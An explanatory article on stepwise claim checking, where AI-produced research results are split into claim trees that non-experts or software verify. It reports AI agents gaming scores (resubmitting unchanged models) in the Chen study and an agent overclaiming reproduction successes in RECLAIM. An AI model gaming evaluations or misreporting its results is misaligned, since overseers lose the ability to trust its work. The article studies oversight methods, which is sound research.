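# Splitting AI research results into small claims that non-experts can check

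## The review problem and what a claim tree is

Stepwise claim checking is a proposed method for reviewing research in which the reviewer judges the small claims behind a result one at a time, rather than the whole result at once. The claims are laid out so that anyone can see which claims support which others. The proposal grew out of work on supervising AI systems, and it has gained practical interest now that AI systems do research themselves. It is meant for non-expert reviewers, which here means anyone who lacks the training, practice or time to assess the whole result unaided. Even a machine learning professor counts as a non-expert if they have only ten minutes for the review.

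### Why the question arises

Ordinary peer review relies on readers who know the field about as well as the writer does. It works as long as there are enough of these readers to check the results, but AI systems increase the number of results without increasing the number of qualified readers.

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post with figures on how much of the company's AI research its own models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means level AL4 on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy, with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI system completes most of a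 task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic states that Claude is not fully autonomous in any area it measured. The index behind these figures is a prototype that the company built from its own work records, including Slack messages. A person is still involved in each task that Claude leads, but that person writes a prompt, receives a finished piece of work and does little of the work in between.

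*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic paper by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), describes research of this kind. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten bad habits out of small language models. These habits, called alignment failures, included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed its own, trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor and got a score from a separate evaluator. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The agents produced 1,601 methods in total, far too many for a person to check by rerunning them. Chen and colleagues therefore required each agent to write a short paper on its method before it saw any result, and had a second AI system compare the paper with the code.

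A later scan of the agents' work found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues report came from the 39 cases. Their safeguards were helped by the fact that public benchmarks (standard test sets) could score the task, and they warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

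Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, find that human attention at Anthropic has become the bottleneck for what AI agents produce. They also find that hiring managers increasingly stress autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise and implementation, which may in time mean fewer supervisors with recent hands-on practice. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that existing data may not capture whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace with its acceleration. Claim trees are an attempt to shorten review for overworked experts and to make it possible for people who have never trained a model.

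### Claim trees, judges and the weakest-link rule

The main terms come from Ought, a research organisation that looked for ways to apply machine learning to deliberation. Factored cognition means dividing a hard mental task among workers who each see only a small part. Ought's *Factored Cognition* illustrates this with a thought experiment. A person with a computer and 15 minutes can answer many questions, but probably not one about an unfamiliar branch of physics. The experiment then allows that person to give up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of themselves, each with its own 15 minutes, and allows every copy to do the same in turn. Ought leaves open which tasks would stay out of reach. Factored cognition is attractive for oversight because people can supervise the steps of the reasoning rather than see only its outcome, a contrast Ought draws in a tutorial also titled *Factored Cognition*.

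Factored evaluation splits up the work of judging a finished answer, rather than the work of producing it. An AI system can reach a result by any method, as long as the system or someone else then lays out the case for it in pieces.

Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, tried this on arguments about film reviews and arranged the pieces in a claim tree. The root claim, at the top, is the conclusion that the reviewer must accept or reject. Subclaims support it, and further subclaims or direct evidence support those. The claims at the bottom are leaf claims, which someone checks directly against evidence. Ought's evidence was quotations from the review. In machine-learning research, it would be a log, a data file or a piece of code.

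A judge is the person or model who rates one step of the tree. For a leaf claim, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether the claim is true. For an inference step, the judge assumes that all the subclaims are true and decides whether the claim above them follows. In Ought's design, a participant saw one step without the others and gave a probability between 0% and 100%. In *ART* (2026), a method for automated claim verification, a language model compares the arguments beneath a claim in pairs, and the outcomes determine how strong the claim is.

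Factored evaluation differs from debate because it uses separate judges, so nobody needs to read the whole argument. In debate, two AI systems (or people) argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. Ought notes that this judge usually looks at the entire exchange before naming a winner.

The separate verdicts must then be combined into one. Ought used the weakest-link rule, accepting the root claim only if every step in its tree was judged valid.

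A review can end in false acceptance, which means accepting a false root claim, or false rejection, which means rejecting a true one. Ought calls these false positives and false negatives, and cares most about reducing false positives. The same priority makes sense for safety research, because a developer who wrongly accepts a method may release a model that still deceives its users, while one who wrongly rejects it loses a useful method or has to test it again.

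Suppose that judges wrongly reject a valid step with probability e, and that their mistakes are independent. Under this rule, a true root claim with n steps survives with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5%, a tree of six steps survives about 74% of the time and a tree of fifty steps about 8% of the time. True claims with long trees are therefore likely to be rejected unless judges are very accurate or several of them rate each step. A false root claim with one bad step is accepted only if the judge of that step misses the flaw. If that judge misses it three times in ten, the chance of false acceptance is at most 30%, however many sound steps the tree has. Reviewers can also move the threshold above which a probability counts as a pass. A higher threshold gives fewer false acceptances and more false rejections.

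### An invented example

The following example is invented, but its parts resemble the checks in the study by Chen and colleagues. An AI system has developed method M for training language models and submits this root claim: *training method M lowers a model's rate of deceptive answers without lowering its general ability.* The baseline is a model trained in the ordinary way, without M. Five leaf claims support the root claim directly.

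1. *No test prompt appears in the training data.* Test prompts are the questions that researchers put to the model when they measure it, and a model that met them in training could do well from memory. The reviewer opens the file of test prompts and the file of training data and searches the second for entries from the first. A short script can run through the full list.

2. *M and the baseline start from the same model and use the same compute.* Compute is the amount of processor work that goes into training. The reviewer opens the configuration file and the training log of each run, compares the names of the starting models, and compares the processor hours.

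3. *The automatic grader agrees with human labels on 98% of a sample of the baseline's answers.* The grader is a program, often itself a language model, that marks each answer as deceptive or honest, because people cannot read them all. The reviewer opens a spreadsheet with the sampled answers, the human label for each and the grader's label beside it, and counts the rows that match.

4. *The grader reports 18% deceptive answers for the baseline and 7% for M.* The reviewer opens the grader's output for each model, counts the answers marked deceptive and divides by the total.

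5. *The general ability score changes by less than one point.* The score comes from a fixed set of test questions unrelated to deception. The reviewer opens the two score reports and subtracts. Chen and colleagues have a stricter statistical version of this check, with tests of mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. They disqualify a method if, on any one of these tests, the whole 95% confidence interval for the trained model lies below that of the original.

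None of these checks requires the reviewer to have trained a model. Most involve opening two files and comparing or counting what is in them, and a patient person with written instructions could finish them in an afternoon.

The sixth step is the inference step, which has no file to open. A judge assumes the five leaf claims are true and decides whether the root claim follows. The argument that it does is that deceptive answers fell from 18% to 7%, and that memory of the test prompts, a better starting model or a longer training run cannot explain the fall. In addition, the grader's marks match what people call deception, and the ability score hardly changed. If the judge finds this argument convincing and the five leaf claims pass, the root claim passes under the weakest-link rule.

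A tree for a full-length paper would have more levels. For instance, the claim about the starting model and the compute would split into two claims, each with its own log.

### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can check three things about a number in a research result: whether the researchers obtained it, whether it means what they say it means, and whether their conclusion follows from it. The reviewer can be sure of one of these and quite wrong about another.

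Chen and colleagues' comparison of agents with human researchers is a real example. They collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten alignment failures, and on all seven the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. A reviewer with access to the evaluator's files could confirm those scores, but interpreting them is harder. They measure how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect benchmark result a method closes, and Chen and colleagues call such evaluations only proxies for how a model misbehaves in actual use. The result also does not prove that the agents are better researchers than the people. The people had up to eight hours for an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues decline to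 treat the result as a direct comparison. They conclude that agents can supply promising methods at a scale that people cannot match, and that people can then refine them.

In the example of method M, a reviewer can use the grader's output files to settle whether anyone obtained the figures of 18% and 7%. The spreadsheet of human labels is evidence about whether those figures measure deception. To judge whether the root claim follows, the reviewer has to examine the inference step. From the first question to the third, the files become less useful and knowledge of how such experiments go wrong becomes more useful.

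### Three views and four questions

Some people think non-experts can check a result one step at a time, and that enough sound verdicts on single steps amount to a sound verdict on the whole. Others would have software check the claims and leave people only the judgments that software cannot make. Critics argue that research has to be understood as a whole, so separate verdicts cannot replace a reader who understands all of it.

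Four questions divide these views:

- Can a non-expert judge a single step alone, without the surrounding argument?
- Can anyone find a flawed step in a long argument? The hard case is the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which almost every step is right and neither side can say which one is wrong.
- Do flaws in machine-learning research sit inside claims or between them? A cross-claim flaw leaves every leaf claim true and appears only when someone compares two or more claims.
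- Can a reviewer check framing choices and missing evidence at all? Framing choices are decisions about what to measure, compare, count or leave out, and researchers make them before they write down any claim.

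## The case for letting non-experts check one step at a time

The idea that non-experts can review research in small steps began as an answer to the wider problem of getting good work from someone who knows more than you do and may not share your interests. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, described this problem in a 2019 talk. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and Ought donor, helped devise strategies for Ought's judges.

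### Delegating a question that has no quick test

Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* starts with a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it, saying the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it, saying it pays for itself over ten years. The experts may care only about the score or payment their answer earns, and the person cannot tell which answer deserves the higher score.

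Non-experts can quickly check the results of some work. For example, anyone can count the territory at the end of a game of Go or see whether a company's revenue went up. But the results of a medical decision can take years to appear and are hard to interpret even then. Non-experts can't reliably judge the decision by reading the expert's reasoning either, because people consult experts when they lack the knowledge to follow all of it.

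Ought's solution is to start with questions that the person can grade, such as which factors the ten most relevant Reddit posts on the surgery discuss. If one expert lists appearance, cost and complications, and another lists fraud and cancer, the person can read the posts and reward the more accurate list. The person can grade answers about the factors in the latest clinical trial the same way. With those answers, the person can grade harder questions, first about which factors to consider at all, then about how surgery and glasses compare on them, and finally about which to choose. If grading works at every level, an expert who cares only about the score does best by giving a good answer to the final question.

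Each subquestion can also go to a new judge. Stuhlmüller's demonstration concerned Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Two experts had read the Wikipedia article and disagreed about whether the plan could have worked. The judge, who had not read it, asked for the best argument for one answer and then asked how strong that argument was. The argument rested on a small boat that the TV programme *MythBusters* had built from the same material. For a later subquestion, a judge only had to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that the idea would work at full size, and could do so from two quotations from the article.

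The hope for research is that a reviewer who cannot judge whether method M makes a model less deceptive can still judge each reason for thinking it does. Ought wanted judges to eventually spot-check experts' complex arguments in fields the judges knew nothing about.

### From producing answers in pieces to judging them in pieces

Ought's early experiments used factored generation, in which participants break a task into easier tasks, hand those out and combine the solutions. In Ought's example, a participant is asked "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" and returns a list. In factored evaluation, the participant sees two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and says which is better. If the sentence is long, factored generation might give each clause to a different worker and merge the lists. Factored evaluation would start from two finished lists and send a judge only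 the words on which they differ.

Ought switched to evaluation in March 2019 and gave four reasons in a progress update that October. Some of these reasons are stronger than others when applied to evaluating research results.

If experts can already answer well, there is little point in rebuilding their skill out of small tasks. Ought wanted to count AI systems trained end to end among these experts, meaning systems trained on the final result without supervision of the steps in between. This argument has become stronger since 2019, when Ought's own program for breaking up questions, based on the language model GPT-2, answered about 30% of a set of multi-part questions correctly. The Claude agents in the study by Chen and colleagues devised their training methods without anyone dividing the work for them. But Ought's condition was that someone can evaluate the output, so relying on existing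 ability depends entirely on checking.

**Checking is often easier than producing.** Ought used Sudoku as an example. A solution is right if each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit once. These 27 checks require no judgment and together cover everything. The result doesn't depend on who solved the puzzle or how many wrong grids they tried first.

Research is different on each of these points. Counting the grader's marks for method M is much like checking a row, but no rulebook lists every way the comparison with the baseline could be misleading. Discarded attempts also matter, because the best score from many tries is weaker evidence than the same score from a single try, although the two log files may look alike. A check can also take as much work as the original research, since a reviewer who distrusts the training log has to train the model again.

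How much easier it is to check a result than to produce it also depends on the kind of research. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes this point about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and argues that the types people can evaluate well are the most promising to automate. *DeepFact* (2026) found that even domain experts were unreliable at labelling claims in written research reports. Those claims were checked against the scientific literature, so the finding is weak evidence about a reviewer who compares two files, but it does weaken the assumption that a claim is easy to check because it is short. Checking a result can also be far easier than producing it and still be too hard for a non-expert.

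**Trees for generation grow very large.** After a few experiments, Ought found that breaking down any interesting task this way took an enormous amount of work. One remedy was to let experts summarise whole branches and let an adversary choose which ones to open, which was already close to factored evaluation. Evaluation saves work in research because a reviewer can ignore most of what the researchers tried and judge the case for the final result. But Ought reported that evaluation trees grow large too, and one ran for over two months without reaching an answer. Ought then required the honest and malicious experts to agree on a single path to explore, which works only if the honest expert knows where the other's answer is weak.

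**Evaluation yields a training signal.** Factored generation gives an AI system examples to copy, but a system that cannot copy them exactly needs some measure of which imperfect copy is better. If the example answer is "dog, cat, yard", the example alone does not settle whether leaving out "yard" is worse than adding "chased". A judge can compare the two lists and choose the better one, and that choice can serve as the reward in training. The same applies to research, but a system trained on judges' verdicts learns whatever wins them, including ways to exploit the judges' mistakes. Training therefore selects for errors that these judges miss, whereas a reviewer who reads a paper once faces whatever errors happen to be in it.

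### Supervising the process rather than the outcome

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022) later extended the argument from judging answers to building the systems that produce them. It places AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, training adjusts every part of a system until the final result scores well, even if the individual parts have no clear purpose. At the other, people understand what each step is for and supervise it directly. In the same way, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even though they had not watched many similar telescopes succeed.

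Ought's example for research was a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reader makes the question precise, searches for papers, and checks whether each one addresses the question, is a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. They drop the papers that fail and summarise the rest. A supervisor can judge each step without knowing whether iron helps.

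Ought preferred this approach for two reasons. First, many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, policy and alignment research itself, don't produce outcomes soon enough to train on. Second, when outcomes can be measured, a capable system may learn to raise its score without doing the task. The agents that resubmitted unchanged models in the study by Chen and colleagues are a mild example. A supervisor might reward them based on the score alone, but would not after checking the step.

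This conflicts somewhat with Ought's position in 2019, when it accepted any route to an answer as long as judges could evaluate the answer. In 2022 it wanted the route itself to consist of understandable steps. The difference matters to a reviewer because a claim tree that an AI system writes after finishing its work is a justification, and may have little to do with how the system got the result. Training logs are closer to a record of the process, as are the short papers that Chen and colleagues made their agents write before seeing any score.

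Ought admitted that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that it had replaced more structured systems in computer vision and language processing. But Ought thought it was still an open question which approach would prevail. According to Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, Ought based its research assistant, Elicit, on supervising reasoning processes. Elicit later became an independent company, according to Ought's *Updates* page.

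*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* objects to a related scheme by the writer Holden Karnofsky. In that scheme, a supervisor audits occasional steps of a project, and the AI system learns only from how good each step looks. Suppose the system is designing an aeroplane and proposes to ask a bolt supplier about the temperature at which it tempers its steel. An auditor would need to know a lot about the design so far to tell whether this is a good idea. The essay concludes that a useful audit might take almost as much work as redoing the project.

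The objection is weaker when applied to the review of finished work. A reviewer only has to check whether a stated claim holds, whereas Karnofsky's auditor has to recognise the one useful proposal among perhaps a million similar ones, because the system isn't working toward the project's success. Still, some steps in a research result resemble the question to the bolt supplier. For example, whether the researchers picked a suitable test of deception may depend on what they learned from tests they abandoned, which may not be recorded in any file.

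### Asking narrow experts what an answer is not

A more recent proposal, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025), also relies on small, local verdicts but doesn't use a tree. It builds on the fact that specialists can often rule out an answer when they cannot give the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have.

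The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options and needs one specialist per option. For each question, the organisers pick a specialist at random and ask them whether their option is correct. If they say yes, that option is recorded as the answer, and if they say no, it gets a complementary label, which marks it as wrong.

Suppose an AI system with unknown accuracy A answers the questions that received a no. When it is right, it always avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When it is wrong, it has picked one of K − 1 wrong options, and since the organisers chose the specialist at random, that option is the ruled-out one with probability 1/(K − 1). The share q of questions on which the system avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

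q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1),

which gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

People can estimate a system's accuracy without knowing the right answer to any of the questions. With four options, a system that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Complementary labels give a less precise estimate, so the organisers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) of them to match the precision of n correct answers. That is almost four times as many in the example above, and 71 times as many for a system with 20% accuracy on questions with sixteen options. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the estimates from the "no" and "yes" answers, giving more weight to the more precise one.

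Yin and colleagues tested this on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the model's accuracy was 77.97% when scored with the full answer key. Estimates from 300 complementary labels averaged 77.00%, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 points for estimates from 300 correct answers. Combining correct answers with a larger set of complementary labels gave estimates that averaged 77.97%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The method did badly on a small set of Japanese financial reports from sixteen industries, where complementary labels alone gave 10.75% and correct answers gave 19.35%. They also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better agent designs, which found designs that beat hand-made ones on three benchmarks.

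Yin and colleagues used no specialists in these experiments. They generated the specialists' verdicts from the answer keys, so every verdict was correct. The results therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether people can supply such verdicts. The method also estimates average accuracy over many questions, so a developer could use it to learn how often a system is right, but not whether method M works. For open-ended problems, Yin and colleagues suggest something like debugging, where engineers each confirm that a fault does not come from their own component. But if the fault lies in how two components fit together, every engineer can truthfully say that their own component is not at fault.

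### What the view has to assume

The case for stepwise checking depends on four assumptions.

Each step must be small enough for a non-expert to judge. Dividing an argument does not guarantee this, because most of the difficulty can end up in one step. For example, five of the six steps for method M are file checks, and the inference step requires most of the expertise. Ought's judges accepted some false claims partly because individual steps were still too complex.

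Judges' errors must also average out. Ought planned to give the same step to several people and let them vote. If each judge errs 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority vote of five about 6%. Voting does not help when the judges all make the same mistake, and people with no training in a field may well overlook the same things.

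The tree must cover everything that matters. Under the weakest-link rule, the root claim can fail because of a bad step in the tree, but not because a step is missing. For example, the tree for method M contains no claim about how many versions of M the AI system tried before it reported this one, and a judge who sees only one step has no reason to ask about the others.

Finally, whoever writes the tree must be honest, or someone must check their work. In its experiments with two experts, Ought told one to be as accurate and honest as possible and the other to trick the judge. When asked at the 2019 talk whether the honest expert was rewarded, Stuhlmüller said that rewarding honesty was the way to do it in the long run, but that Ought was relying on participants to do the right thing at the time. Reviewers cannot rely on this with an AI system trained to get its results accepted, because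 the system can choose which claims to write down and where to divide them. They need an opponent with a reason to attack the tree, as in debate, or records of the work that the system could not edit.

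## The case for letting software check the claims and people the remainder

Ought wanted a person to judge every step of a claim tree. Several systems from 2026 give most of the steps to software instead. A language model splits a paper into claims, other programs compare the claims with the code, the data and earlier research, and people handle the rest. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this division most directly. Its system, which comments on unfinished papers, compares numbers with tables and text with code, and reruns experiments. People decide whether the question was worth asking and whether the result matters.

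The main argument for this view is the number of claims. When annotators listed every checkable claim in 60 papers to test a system called FactReview, they found 7,300, about 120 per paper. Few reviewers have time for 120 checks, and according to Lin and colleagues they rarely open a paper's code. Many of the checks are also routine. For example, software could do the five file checks for method M within minutes.

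### How one system reaches a verdict

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a paper and any code released with it, and returns a list of claims, each with evidence, a verdict and advice for the reviewer. One test case was a paper on a program that generates 3D city scenes from a written description.

First, a language model reads the whole paper and lists every explicit claim that someone could check separately. It splits a sentence into two claims if the parts need different evidence. The system then confirms that each claim's source passage appears in the paper, to guard against invented claims. The model also notes what kind of evidence each claim needs and whether it is a core claim, meaning one that directly supports the paper's main contribution. It found 116 claims in the city-scene paper. They form a list rather than a claim tree because FactReview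 doesn't record which claims support which.

Four AI agents then look for evidence. One searches for earlier work that the paper fails to cite and checks whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them. Another works through the mathematical derivations. A third compares the paper's description of the model, training and evaluation with the code. The last examines the experiments, including whether each conclusion was tested by an experiment and whether the comparisons are fair.

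Two problems came up in the city-scene paper at this stage. The paper credited one component with contributing most to quality, but in its own test, removing that component worsened the quality score by 4.49 points, while removing a different one worsened it by 15.38. The code also took its rendering instructions from a set of ready-made descriptions, so it was unclear whether the user's text had any effect.

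Some claims can only be settled by running the code. The system writes a plan with the command to run and the value the paper reports. Once the user approves the plan and its cost, an agent runs the code in an isolated environment. If the run fails, the agent may correct software versions, file paths and launch settings in up to three rounds, but it may not change the experiment. A completed run counts as evidence only if it used the same dataset, metric and model as the claim.

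FactReview planned seven experiments for the city-scene paper. One worked at first, and three worked after repairs. In one of them, the agent gave the program the same scene twice, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". The renderer received identical descriptions both times. In another, two runs gave quality scores of about 392 and 390, compared with 369 in the paper (lower is better).

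Finally, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and whether it supports or contradicts the claim, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to those judgments. A claim is *Supported* if at least two thirds of the relevant checks found enough evidence for it and no contradiction remains. It is *Flawed* if no reasonable explanation could justify it, *Questioned* if the researchers might be able to resolve the doubt, and *Unverified* if there is too little evidence. FactReview marked the city-scene paper's claims about text control and performance as *Questioned*. It does not recommend whether to accept or reject a paper.

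Yue and colleagues got better results with fixed rules than with a language model applying the same rules to the same evidence. The fixed rules marked 6.8% of problematic claims as Supported, while the model marked 12.4%.

### How much the systems catch

Yue and colleagues tested FactReview on 300 papers, including accepted and rejected conference papers, journal articles and 52 papers written by AI. They counted as errors the 3,050 claims that annotators had labelled Flawed or Questioned. FactReview flagged 76.4% of these errors, wrongly marked 6.8% as Supported and gave no verdict on the remaining 17% or so. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, received the same instructions. It flagged 70.6% and wrongly marked 15.3% as Supported.

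FactReview marked 77.6% of the 4,033 sound claims as Supported. The other 22.4% is an upper limit on its false alarm rate, because it includes claims that the system left Unverified without criticising them.

These scores mostly reflect how well the system reads. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code, and only eight of those gave a result the system could use as evidence. Searching the literature helped more than any other check, and without it the share of errors caught fell by 14.6 percentage points. The answer key is partly a matter of judgment. Two annotators who independently labelled the same 500 claims agreed on 82.6% of them.

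Lin and colleagues had the same difficulty with running code. They took 40 papers whose researchers had released code and data, and found an average of 44 experimental claims per paper. PaperDoctor turned about 15 of these into plans and could run about eight. Only about three per paper reproduced the reported result without reservations.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, studied research by AI agents. Their system, ReAgent, compares an agent's report with the code behind it and then reruns the experiments. They started with 188 projects from a single automated research system and excluded 92 because the report, code, data or trained model was missing. They audited the other 96 by hand, with AI models suggesting possible problems. They defined an error as a mismatch between report and code, such as a method that the code never used, a result typed directly into the program,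 or test answers that leaked into training.

The audit found mismatches in 28 projects. Shen and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that ReAgent caught 23 of these and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 clean projects, a false-alarm rate of about 24%. About two in five of its warnings were wrong. Codex did worse, catching 19 and wrongly flagging 47.

The audit also showed that reproducing a project's numbers is not enough to verify its report. Of the 96 projects, 33 reproduced their reported figures, but eight of those 33 had code that did not match the report. A reviewer who only reran the experiments would have passed all eight, while ReAgent caught seven by reading the code. Shen and colleagues add that a project can match its report even when the experiment is badly designed, which ReAgent does not check for.

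Both FactReview and ReAgent start from the paper's claims, so they can overlook things that appear only in the code. *Dude* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple team of agents that searched from the code as well as the paper. Adding the search from the code raised the share of known mismatches caught from 58.7% to 75.0%, but lowered the share of warnings that were correct from 91.5% to 74.2%, because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention. Liu, Zhao and colleagues report that their system, Dude, which filters out such details, improves on simpler methods on both measures.

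### Reproducing a paper's central result

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can reproduce a paper's central claim. It selected one number from each of 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, using the least demanding experiment that still supported the claim. Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts succeeded. The best agent reproduced 41% of papers when the researchers had released the code, data and trained model. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

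A failed attempt doesn't mean the paper is wrong, so these figures are not error-detection rates. In 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment and still missed the reported number. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproduction to compare with, so they could not tell whether the agent, random variation or the hardware was responsible. They also left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so stronger agents may do better.

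The agents judged their own work poorly. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 of the 128 reported successes, but a separate language model that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 10 of those 43. The strongest agent, by contrast, claimed only 19 successes when it had 27. A reviewer therefore needs the logs as well as the agent's summary.

*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) tests a stricter procedure called Paper-replication. The agent lists the results it has to reproduce, called targets, and sets a standard for each. It then rebuilds the method from the paper without seeing the original code, and it cannot finish until its evidence for every target has passed a set of automatic checks. Codex did this three times for each of four papers and matched all 158 targets. Hans and Bilionis planted no errors, so the perfect score does not measure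 how many errors the procedure would catch.

The differences between runs matter more for claim checking. For one paper, the agent listed 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third, where it counted the panels of a figure separately. For another, it listed 9, 9 and 15, because one run included claims from the appendix. Under the weakest-link rule, such differences can decide whether a paper passes. At the 5% error rate in the earlier calculation, a sound paper passes 66% of the time when split into 8 claims and 28% when split into 25.

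The standards varied as well. In a separate check, Hans and Bilionis compared 39 numerical results with thresholds based on the accuracy reported in the original papers, and two fell outside them. One had an error of 4.8% against a threshold of 1%. The procedure had accepted both because they met the agent's own standards. When an agent chooses both the claims and the standards, it makes part of the judgment before any check begins.

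### Formal proof as the limiting case

This approach works completely in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and from results it has already accepted. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls this the purest case of a field where a verifier, rather than the AI's own judgment, determines which results count.

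Lean checks every inference step in a proof's claim tree. Its error rate on a single step is close to zero, so a proof with a million steps is about as safe as one with six. As with a Sudoku grid, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or how many failed attempts came first. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Lean can't check a proof in ordinary prose, even one written by the same AI system, so a mathematician has to follow the argument.

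Some other fields come fairly close. Ding and colleagues mention FunSearch, which used a language model to propose programs for mathematical problems and a separate evaluator to run and score each one. The score showed whether a program was good, so nobody had to trust the language model's opinion.

Machine-learning results, such as a finding that method M makes a model less deceptive, can't be derived from a set of axioms. The evidence is a measurement on a sample of prompts, and someone has to judge whether it supports a broader conclusion. The measurement can also change from run to run. When Codex repeated one experiment three times for Hans and Bilionis, the error in an estimated coefficient was 7.3%, 0.14% and 0.014%. All three were acceptable by their threshold, which a person had chosen.

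Ding and colleagues examined nine systems that run a full research cycle by themselves. They found that only one put its results through a validated external check within the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

### Whether the person at the end adds a real check

The main objection to this division of labour is that a person who reviews the software's work may only appear to check it. The reviewer sees claims the software selected, evidence it found and verdicts it reached. If the reviewer mostly agrees with those verdicts, the review adds little scrutiny, even though a person has signed off on the result.

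FactReview found that reviewers who had its report spent an average of 24.8 minutes on a paper. With about 120 claims per paper, that is roughly 12 seconds per claim, which is some reason for concern. The report also lists Supported claims last, so a hurried reviewer is least likely to look at the claims that the software has wrongly approved.

A reviewer who wants to check further may also lack the material to do so. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. They propose a checklist of what developers should disclose, which would at least give reviewers more to examine.

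The developers of these systems have two replies. One is that the systems cite evidence for every verdict, so people can reject bad ones. Lin and colleagues had 25 graduate students judge 1,299 of PaperDoctor's findings on their own draft papers. The students accepted 70.6% of the findings as real problems. They rejected 25% of the findings labelled definite errors and 18% of those labelled warnings, so they were not deferring to the labels.

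The other reply is that people find more problems in less time with the software than without it. Yue and colleagues had reviewers assess 36 papers under three conditions. Without software, they found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 95.6 minutes. They found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes with Codex's report, and 9.4 in 24.8 minutes with FactReview's.

Both replies are stronger on false alarms than on missed errors. A reviewer can trace a mistaken criticism back to its evidence and dismiss it, but when the software misses a flaw, there is no criticism to check. The improvement from 5.6 to 9.4 problems could also have come largely from reviewers copying correct findings out of the report. A better test would plant errors the software is known to miss and count how many the reviewers find.

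Some evidence suggests that people would find errors of this kind if they read the paper first. FactReview's reports covered 77.2% of the confirmed problems that reviewers had found alone, so the software missed 22.8% of them. Asking people to write down their concerns before they open the report would preserve this contribution, but it would use up much of the time the software saves.

None of these systems' evaluations included non-expert reviewers. The FactReview study recruited ten master's and PhD students who had reviewed papers before, and gave them papers from their own research areas. Yue and colleagues warn that the findings may not hold for people with other levels of expertise. The students who judged PaperDoctor's findings had written the drafts themselves. In the evaluations of ReAgent, RECLAIM and Paper-replication, no human reviewers used the software's output.

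The results may well be worse for non-experts, because the software takes over the work they could most easily have done. For method M, people would be left with only the inference step. An experienced researcher could spend the saved afternoon on it, but it is the step a non-expert is least able to judge.

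## The case that research has to be understood as a whole

Critics of stepwise checking doubt that anyone can judge the final inference well without understanding most of the research behind it. Much of their evidence comes from observing how people divide up intellectual work in companies and experiments.

### Problems that don't divide

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against using factored cognition to align AI. He criticized schemes like Ought's thought experiment about delegating to copies of oneself, which he compared to an infinitely large bureaucracy. He warned that his account of his intuitions was deliberately one-sided and that his considered views were usually less critical.

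Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on production lines and in competitive markets with interchangeable products. But a strategy that relies on dividing problems must also divide the subproblems, and then their parts. A single subproblem that people can't divide without missing something crucial may spoil the whole result, so examples of successful division do little to answer him. Even if each of 100 subproblems has an independent 99% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%.

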